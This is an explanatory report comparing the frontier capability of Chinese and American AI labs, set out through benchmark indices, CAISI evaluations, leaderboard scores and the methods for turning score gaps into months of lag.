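# Whether Chinese AI labs lag or lead Western developers, and what counts as a breakthrough

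## What it means for one country's labs to be behind

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models, the large programs that hold conversations, write software and work through scientific problems. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. Other estimates from 2026 range from no gap to about nine months. Much of that disagreement is about how to measure the gap.

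### The companies

The American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT and ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini), according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*. Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI also build models, but they are mostly some way behind.

China has dozens of AI developers, but five come up most often. Moonshot AI, a start-up, makes Kimi. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen family. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, began at Tsinghua University and makes GLM. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes its own models, including Seedance, one of the strongest video generators in the world. New developers keep appearing. In June 2026, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it trained without Nvidia chips.

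In practice, comparing the countries means comparing each side's leading lab on a given day. The leading Chinese lab changes often. It was DeepSeek in January 2025 and Moonshot in July 2026. Gul suspects that this comparison misses something, because several Chinese companies may each beat the top American labs at one thing, even if none ever beats them on every measure.

"Western" mostly means American here. Europe's main entrant, the French company Mistral, has been well behind. Its Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's capability scale, while DeepSeek's model from January 2025 scored 139.3. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) leaves Europe out of *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, arguing that Europe has the money and the talent but has not seriously tried. Britain has some claim to Google's work, since Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as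 both American and British.

### Scores and months

Testers compare models with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. Whether a model looks ahead or behind can depend on which benchmark they pick. OpenAI's o1-preview was among the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Epoch AI's *o1-preview* page lists it at 82% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, against 51% for OpenAI's GPT-4o from four months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it is listed at 50%, slightly below the 54% for Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

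Benchmarks also stop separating models once most of them score near the top, and harder tests then replace them. For this reason, SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* groups tests by era, with one set for models from 2022 to 2024 and others for later models. Epoch AI instead fits a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to many benchmarks. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

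How a developer releases a model also matters to the comparison. Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and customers send it requests. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open source more strictly than open weights, because it also includes the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the formal definition of open source requires.

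Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the most advanced American models are closed, so people often use the gap between open and closed models as a stand-in for the gap between the countries. Epoch AI found that the two gaps look similar. The match is inexact because Alibaba has historically kept its largest models closed, and some good open models are American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind the best closed model when it was released in July 2024, closer than DeepSeek came six months later.

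A lab can be behind in score or in time. The gap in score is the difference between the leader's and the follower's scores on a given day. The gap in time is how long the follower took to reach a score after the leader did. Epoch AI calculated that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on average by four months and by 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

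Converting a gap in points into months requires knowing how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning training. A gap of 8 points equals about seven months at 14 points a year and sixteen months at 6. (Epoch AI's own figure is four months, for reasons explained below.) If the leader speeds up from 6 to 14 points a year and the follower stays the same number of points behind, the lag in months falls by more than half.

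Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, a figure from Stanford University's annual AI Index. The models may well be close, but the 2.7% alone doesn't show whether the Americans took two weeks or half a year to cover that distance. On a scale that stops at 100, the leaders' scores bunch together near the top however far apart the models are.

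### Looking back and looking forward

A lag in time can be measured in two ways. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capability.

The best-known pair of models is OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1, both reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek (2025) released R1, with open weights, 130 days (4.3 months) later, on 20 January 2025. R1 crossed several of the score thresholds that o1-preview had already crossed. A threshold is a particular score on a benchmark, such as 50%.

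The 4.3-month gap can be dated in two ways. A backward-looking measure assigns it to January 2025, when DeepSeek reached the level OpenAI had reached in September 2024. A forward-looking measure assigns it to September 2024, because Chinese labs needed another 4.3 months to reach that level. Anyone who plots the gap over time has to choose one, and the choice shifts each point along the time axis by the length of its gap.

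People usually want to know the forward-looking lag, which is how long Chinese models will take to match what American models can do now. Nobody can measure it for today yet, so an analyst has to wait or forecast. Chinese models have yet to cross some thresholds that American models have crossed, and an analyst who counts only the thresholds that both have crossed leaves out the slowest cases and underestimates the lag.

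Enough time has passed to measure how far behind Chinese labs were in early 2025. When R1 came out, OpenAI's best public model was the full o1, which scores 142.3 in Epoch AI's table against 139.3 for R1. An updated R1 reached 141.8 on 28 May 2025, which matches o1 because Epoch AI treats scores within one point of each other as equal. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking clearly passed o1 on 25 July, with 145.3. Counting from o1's release on 17 December 2024, Chinese labs took a little over five months to match it and about seven to clearly pass it. The lag looked shorter in January, when R1 was widely covered in the press, but it could not yet be measured.

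The forward-looking lag for recent models has to be forecast, with wide margins of error. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, scaling01 found a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months and a forward-looking lag of about 11 months. The forward-looking lag runs from April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview, to March 2027, when the trend of Chinese models should reach the same score. The uncertainty range is from under nine months to over fourteen, and it treats Mythos Preview's score as known, although scaling01 had to convert that score from Anthropic's own version of the index.

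### Three ways to compute a lag

Labs release models every few weeks or months, so the best public score rises in steps, and the follower's score nearly always falls between two of the leader's. There are three ways to estimate the lag despite this.

An analyst can measure the lag from the release of the leader's next-higher-scoring model. For R1 on the ECI, that model is o1, which gives a lag of 34 days, or 46 if counted from o1's first appearance on 5 December. This method tends to understate the lag, because OpenAI must have passed R1's level before it reached o1's.

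Counting from OpenAI's next model below R1 in score again gives a lag of 130 days. OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini on 12 September 2024, and they scored 135.3 and 136.4 points. This method tends to overstate the lag, because OpenAI had not publicly reached R1's level by that date. For the same two companies and the same model, the lag is therefore one month or four, depending on the counting method.

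The third way is to fit a trend line through each country's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this method because it isn't biased toward a larger or smaller gap and also shows whether the gap is growing. But the result depends on the choice of curve, and a smooth line hides a real break in the trend. For example, Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind when counted from the next model above it, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, and 5.3 months behind when counted from the next one below, GPT-5.3-Codex. The trend lines gave a larger gap of 6.1 months, probably because K3 was better than the line through its Chinese predecessors would have predicted.

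The choice of index can matter as much as the choice of method. Raschka uses the "next above" rule, counting from the first closed model that matched or beat the follower's score, and finds that R1 was 130 days behind. The same rule gives 34 days on the ECI. The results differ because Raschka uses the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which a model from 12 September 2024 already matched R1.

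Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag in early 2026 depends on a lenient allowance for error. Epoch AI refits its index many times on resampled scores, and counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. If Epoch AI had required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag would have been six months.

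Between releases, the follower's lag grows by a day every day, then drops when its next model arrives. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and Raschka put it 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, though no new American model had entered the comparison. An average over many days, as Epoch AI calculates, will therefore normally be longer than a figure from launch day, when most of the commentary is written.

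### Four questions in one

All these figures are about the best public model, which is what most people mean when they ask who is ahead. "Ahead" could also mean at least three other things.

One way to measure a lag is to compare labs' best internal models, including those they have not released. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced test scores for o1 on 12 September 2024, but the company released only an early version, o1-preview, at the time. DeepSeek later described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1". If that is right, DeepSeek was 34 days behind o1's public release and 130 days behind the announcement of o1's scores. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison, because labs do not usually publish scores for models they are holding back.

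A country can lead the world in research papers while trailing in products in the same year. Stanford figures reported by Caixin Global show the United States ahead on notable models, by 50 to 30, and China ahead on publications. A notable model is one that meets the criteria of Epoch AI's database.

A country's labs can also be behind in producing new ideas. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an essay in a newsletter about open models, distinguishes catching up from inventing "the next paradigm" and argues that catching up is cheaper. OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked before DeepSeek built one, and a lab that follows four months behind may never have had to find the direction itself. But credit for an idea does not always belong to one country. The K3 model's method for handling long texts builds on designs that owe much to university researchers, and Alibaba and Nvidia have adopted related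 designs.

### From years to months

In 2022, China was usually estimated to be years behind. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) cites a figure of "up to five years". Epoch AI's measurements, which start in 2023, show a much smaller gap. The longest was 14 months, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the first Chinese model that beat it, in May 2024. Eight months later, R1 changed the public mood, and American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in value. Since then, the debate has been over how many months China is behind. In July 2026, after Kimi K3, Interconnects put the gap at three to five months, down from a much-debated six to nine. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and found it about eight months behind, with the gap widening, according to The Decoder's *China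 is falling behind in the AI race*.

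## Independent capability tests and the lag they find

The eight-month estimate came from CAISI, part of the standards institute inside the US Department of Commerce. CAISI downloads the weights of Chinese models, runs them on servers it controls and gives them the same tests as American models. Epoch AI runs some tests itself, gathers results from many other testers and fits one index to all of them. Neither organisation sells a model. For models since spring 2025, their results mostly put Chinese labs five to nine months behind, depending on the model and how the lag is measured.

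### From test results to a single score

Both organisations use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. A percentage alone is a poor guide to ability, because someone who scores 90% on an easy exam may be less able than someone who scores 50% on a hard one. CAISI treats AI models as the test-takers and benchmark tasks as the questions.

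In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used the simplest form of the theory, the one-parameter logistic model. Each AI model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between its ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 88% when ability is two units higher, and 12% when it is two units lower.

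The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂), so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. This is a strong assumption, since real models are often good at one kind of task and poor at another.

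CAISI estimates the models' abilities (θ) and the tasks' difficulties (δ) together, by finding the values that best fit a table of which models solved which tasks. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. For V4, the fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five fields (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a field.

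CAISI then scales the scores so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten, as in chess ratings. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14.

If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, its odds of success are 9 to 1. Dividing by 14 gives V4 odds of about 0.64 to 1, or a 39% chance. By the same calculation, V4 should solve a task about 88% of the time if GPT-5.5 solves it 99% of the time, and about 7% of the time if GPT-5.5 solves it 50% of the time. The same 460-point gap can therefore correspond to a difference in success rate of 51, 11 or 43 percentage points.

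CAISI gives each of the two scores a margin of error of plus or minus 28 points. If the errors are independent, the factor of 14 could range from about 11 to 18.

The factor applies to single tasks, not to a benchmark's overall score. On CAISI's hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 scored 32%, so their odds of success differ by a factor of only about five. Overall scores give a smaller factor because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. If half the tasks were trivial and the other half impossible, both models would score 50%, however far apart they were in ability.

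### CAISI's four general evaluations

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (the original R1, its May update, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, which covered security and censorship as well as capability. The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI did not estimate the lag in months.

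In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking within weeks of its release. It judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model at that time, but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek's V3.1. Kimi's scores were uneven. On one set of hacking tasks, CVE-Bench, it scored 14 percentage points higher than V3.1. On another, Cybench, both models scored 40%, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Kimi scored 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8% on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, and 56.2% to GPT-5's 63% on fixing real software faults.

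The V4 evaluation, from May 2026, was the first of the three to state a lag in months. CAISI concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months before V4. A comparison of trend lines through each country's best models also gave a lag of roughly eight months. But in DeepSeek's own tests, V4 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were both released about two months before V4. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999, which gives it three times V4's odds of success on any task.

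In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, so the lag was about six months. Z.ai had placed its model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found that it scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

The change from eight months to six may partly reflect changes in CAISI's tests rather than China catching up. The July evaluation had no abstract-reasoning benchmark, an area in which V4 had done badly, and it added a benchmark on building software exploits. On the eight benchmarks that CAISI used for both models, GLM-5.2 scored 7 points higher than V4 on the hacking puzzles and within about two points of it on the rest. Epoch AI's index suggests that some of the improvement was real. It scores GLM-5.2 at 152.0 and V4 Pro at 149.2, a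 difference equal to two to three months of progress at the American frontier's recent pace.

### The tests behind the eight months

Three of the nine benchmarks account for most of V4's deficit. The table gives the percentages that CAISI reported.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 60 | 44 |
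| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |

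V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on the first three of CAISI's nine benchmarks and by no more than 7 on any of the others. It trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on the first three, was slightly behind on two others, and was ahead on the remaining four. So DeepSeek's claim to have matched Opus 4.6 holds up fairly well on six of the benchmarks but clearly fails on the first three.

The mathematics tests can no longer separate these models. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, so the difference between 97% and 100% is about one problem. In the July evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on SMT 2025, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a far stronger model overall, scored 95.0%. Results like these carry little weight under item response theory. In its one-parameter version, the information a task provides about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving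 the task. This value is 0.25 at a 50% chance and about 0.01 at 99%, so one task that the model solves half the time provides as much information as about 25 that it almost always solves.

Across the nine benchmarks in the table, V4 averages 72% and GPT-5.5 averages 87%. Because these simple averages count every percentage point equally, they make V4 look closer to the frontier than the fitted scores do. The fitted gap is larger because most of the evidence comes from tasks that at least one of the models often fails.

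The largest of the three deficits is also the least certain, because CAISI ran V4 on only a sample of the hacking puzzles. It used the fitted model to estimate the rest, so the 32% is partly a prediction from V4's other results.

### Objections to CAISI's results

CAISI has an interest in finding that Chinese models lag. When it announced the 2025 DeepSeek results, it quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates" and described itself as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. Such an agency could bias the result through its choice of tests without falsifying any scores.

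CAISI replies that it fixed the full set of benchmarks for V4 in advance and did not pick them by their results. That rules out dropping tests because V4 had done well on them, but the set may still have favoured American strengths from the start. CAISI was also selective in how it presented the results. One chart sets DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, where V4 looks level with American models, beside only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 lags. The chart does not show how well V4 did in mathematics.

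The best evidence that CAISI's tests are not seriously biased against Chinese models comes from outside the government. Epoch AI uses a different mix of benchmarks and reaches nearly the same ranking. It scores V4 Pro at 149.2, GPT-5 at 150.0 and the small GPT-5.4 mini at 149.3, and CAISI likewise found V4 close to both GPT models. CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese developers, including that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai released it.

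Another objection is that outsiders cannot check private tests. This applies fully to PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps secret. In May 2026 CAISI promised to describe it in detail later. Secrecy prevents developers from training on the tasks, but it also means taking CAISI's word for the score. The eight-month lag does not depend on PortBench alone, though. The ARC Prize Foundation supplies the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and CAISI describes its collection of hacking puzzles as public. V4 scored more than 30 points below GPT-5.5 on both.

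CAISI might also have run the Chinese models badly. To check, it repeated DeepSeek's own test of V4 on GPQA Diamond and got the same result. It also reproduced Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test. For the mathematics benchmarks, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower. These checks cover only tests where the model answers a question, but two of V4's three worst results came from tasks where a model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools. CAISI ran those tasks with the standard agent built into Inspect, a testing framework from Britain's AI Security Institute, and set a fixed limit on the amount of text a model could process. A different set-up might have suited V4 better. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in set-up.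 The set-up is a less likely explanation for V4's poor result on ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI does not list as an agent task.

For the capability tests in its July comparison, CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower the scores. That is the right way to measure what a model can do, but customers got versions with the safeguards on and could not always use the full capability that CAISI measured. This matters to anyone using the scores to choose a model.

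Cost is also disputed. CAISI compared V4's price with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after it excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token (the unit of text by which developers bill). V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. The comparison counted only tasks that both models solved. It left out PortBench because CAISI's method could not handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of a technical fault with GPT-5.4 mini.

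V4's advantage is more convincing because the one rival in the comparison was a cheap model. The comparison doesn't show how much a customer would save by using V4 instead of GPT-5.5, or how often V4 would fail at the same work. The result is a change from September 2025, when CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

### Epoch AI's index and its seven-month average

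The ECI applies the same theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Each benchmark has a slope, α, and a difficulty, D, which is the capability at which a model should score 50%. A model with capability C has an expected score of σ(α(C − D)). Epoch AI notes that a benchmark with a steep slope soon stops being useful, because a small gain in capability takes models from low scores to high ones. A benchmark with a shallow slope separates models over a wider range of capability.

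The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150 points. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model and refits the whole index when new results arrive, so an old model's score can change slightly. To make the points more concrete, Epoch AI compared them with the time horizon measured by METR, a group that tests AI agents. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in about half of its attempts. When the index began, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of that length.

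Epoch AI calculated the average lag of seven months day by day. For each day, it took the best Chinese model released so far and found the last date when the best American model was no better, treating differences of up to one point as a tie. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI excluded the first model on each side, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B, because neither was likely to have been at the true frontier. The data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

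The table uses Epoch AI's scores from 1 September 2026 to show how long Chinese labs took to pass each American record from o3 onwards. It leaves out two models that raised the record by less than half a point.

| American record | Released | ECI | First Chinese model with a higher score | Released | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | 27 January 2026 | 9.4 |
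| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 (150.9) | 7 April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max (153.6) | 19 May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 16 July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | 16 July 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | None by 1 September 2026 | | More than 5.9 |

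The five completed cases average about seven months. The times get shorter down the table, which suggests Chinese labs are catching up somewhat, but the most recent cases are the incomplete ones. GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June, were also still ahead of every Chinese model. Some margins are small. GLM-5.1 beat GPT-5 by less than a point, so a slight revision of the index could shift the date of that crossing by weeks.

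Epoch AI warns that its index may understate how far open-weight models lag, because they tend to do worse on private benchmarks and because closed labs sometimes hold back their best models. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the warning applies to them.

Chinese progress in the summer of 2026 was fast. An updated DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 13 August, scored 155.2, 6 points more than the April version. The American frontier takes about five months to gain that much, and DeepSeek took less than four. CAISI's eight-month figure applies to the April version.

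### Kimi K3 on two indices

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and people soon began to argue that China had caught up. scaling01 put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. The same analysis found a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the popular Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and coding. Trend lines gave lags of 6.1 months on the ECI and 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index.

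Kimi K3 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on both the Artificial Analysis index and Epoch AI's ECI, but the indices differ on when an American lab first reached that level. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored just above Opus 4.8 and below Fable 5, which Anthropic had released 49 and 37 days earlier, respectively. Epoch AI later gave K3 a score of 157.3 and Opus 4.8 a score of 157.7. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed that level on the ECI on 5 March, so Opus 4.8 did not set a record when it came out in May.

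scaling01 prefers the ECI for comparing general capability, because the Artificial Analysis index ignores differences in difficulty between its benchmarks and uses weights chosen by hand. CAISI's equal weighting of fields is a choice made by hand too, although its method does take difficulty into account. The Artificial Analysis index may still be a better guide to everyday usefulness, as scaling01 acknowledges. A company that wants an agent to do office work may reasonably care more about the one-month lag than the five-month one.

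Epoch AI had not yet scored K3 in July, so scaling01 estimated its ECI score in two ways. Converting K3's Artificial Analysis result gave 158.3. Computing a score directly from the few available benchmarks gave 155.5, which scaling01 used. This figure was lower partly because K3 did poorly on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi pointed out that K3's preliminary score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend.

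Epoch AI later gave K3 a score of 157.3, almost two points higher. That score is still between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the estimated lag remains 4.4 to 5.3 months. With the higher score, K3 looks somewhat better than the earlier Chinese trend. Epoch AI's trend line for American reasoning models reached 157.3 around 10 February 2026, five months before K3.

The uncertainty is larger than that range suggests. Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which on the same trend line means a lag of about seven months at the lower end and three at the upper. The ECI is therefore good evidence that K3 had not caught up, but weak evidence for whether the lag was, say, four months or six. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, cannot narrow the estimate because it covers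 only cyber capabilities.

scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 if the trends on the Artificial Analysis index continued, but on the ECI the two trend lines never cross. The ECI forecast for China as a whole reaches Mythos Preview's score in March 2027. Separate trend lines for the two most promising labs reach it sooner, on 23 December 2026 for Moonshot and 31 December for Z.ai. Both dates imply a lag of a little under nine months, though the ranges are wide, at 7 to 11 months for Moonshot and 7 to 12 for Z.ai.

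These earlier dates deserve some caution because picking the labs with the steepest recent progress favours labs that have just had a good run, and a line through a handful of releases can change a lot with the next one. But they can be tested soon. To meet them, a Chinese lab would need a score of about 161 by the end of 2026, nearly 4 points above K3.

### The American jump in the autumn

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since set a record of 174 on the ECI, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, raising the level Chinese labs have to match. Extending Epoch AI's earlier trend line to mid-November 2026 gives 168, with 174 at the very top of its 90% range.

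Kimi K3 scores nearly 17 points below Fable 5.2 on the ECI, which is more than a year of progress at the frontier's usual rate. This gap overstates the lag between the countries because K3 is four months older. A fair comparison needs ECI scores for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which are too new for the September data. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the top closed models by about 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

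K3 alone allows a rough forecast of when Moonshot will match Fable 5.2. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot had been gaining about 14 ECI points a year. At that rate, Moonshot would take a little over 14 months to go from K3's 157 to Fable 5.2's 174, reaching it around the end of September 2027. That is between ten and eleven months after Fable 5.2, close to the 11-month lag that scaling01 forecast for Mythos Preview. This forecast assumes that Moonshot keeps the same pace and that Epoch AI's later revisions of the index leave both scores roughly unchanged.

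A lead of that size on the index does not translate directly into a lead at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

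## Leaderboards, developers' own scores and open-weight rankings

Independent testers mostly put Chinese labs five to nine months behind. News reports more often cite public leaderboards and developers' own announcements, which usually show a smaller gap, sometimes a few per cent or a few weeks.

### Arena and the 2.7% gap

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by users' votes. A user types a request, sees answers from two models without knowing which is which, and picks the better one. Arena then calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes. Like CAISI's scores, these use the scale used for chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

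In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464. Stanford's AI Index reports this 39-point difference as a 2.7% gap, a percentage of the Chinese model's score. On that scale, a 39-point lead means the American model should win about 56% of the votes between the two.

The 2.7% has no comparable meaning, because Arena's zero is arbitrary. Only the difference between two ratings matters, so Arena could subtract 1,000 from every score without changing its predictions. The two models would then have 503 and 464 points, and the same 39-point lead would be a gap of 8.4%. Arena did move its scale in May 2025, when it began to correct scores by default for style, such as the length and formatting of answers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of open models, adds 59.2 points to earlier scores to keep them comparable.

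The 56% depends on what people ask. If both models handle most requests well, the votes will split almost evenly, however far apart the models are on hard problems. A narrow lead on Arena is therefore compatible with the large deficits that CAISI found in hacking and abstract reasoning. It is also good evidence that someone with an ordinary request would often be just as happy with the Chinese model's answer.

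The size of a percentage gap can depend on the test used. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, and a figure of roughly 3% was circulating by October. The drop could mean that China halved the gap in four months, or that the tests changed. In late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 58 points to 55 on one version of the Artificial Analysis index, a gap of 5%. On the next version, published four days later, it led by 58 to 46, a gap of 21%. Bloomberg's figures are hard to interpret without the underlying scores and formula, and even with those, a percentage would not show how many months China lags.

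### How Artificial Analysis weights its tests

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and combines the results into an Intelligence Index, a weighted average from 0 to 100. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* divides the current version, the fifth, into four equally weighted categories. Private tests are tests whose tasks or answers are not public.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight | Private |
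|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce documents for long business projects | 15% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across business software | 5% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Write changes that a software project would accept | 15% | Yes |
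| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks at a command line | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Complete research tasks at a command line | 15% | No |
| Science | CritPt, hard subset | Solve physics problems | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions without making things up | 15% | Yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard exam questions | 10% | No |

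The index mostly measures how well models work as agents. The two business-software tests, the two command-line tests and FrontierCode make up 60% of it, so a lab that concentrates on agents can climb quickly. The tests are also mainly in English, so the index leaves out any advantage Chinese models have in Chinese.

Some of the scores depend on judgement. In AA-Briefcase, three AI models check each submission against a list of requirements and compare it with rival models' submissions. The results become a chess-style rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A gain of 100 rating points adds 5 percentage points to the test score and 0.75 points to the whole index. A different divisor would change how much the same gain counts.

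All the judges on this test are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis uses a panel to reduce the risk that a judge favours models from its own family, but a panel with no Chinese model could still favour the American style of answer. Any effect on the index is probably small, since most of the other tests use automatic checks or compare answers with a known solution.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that the lead was gone

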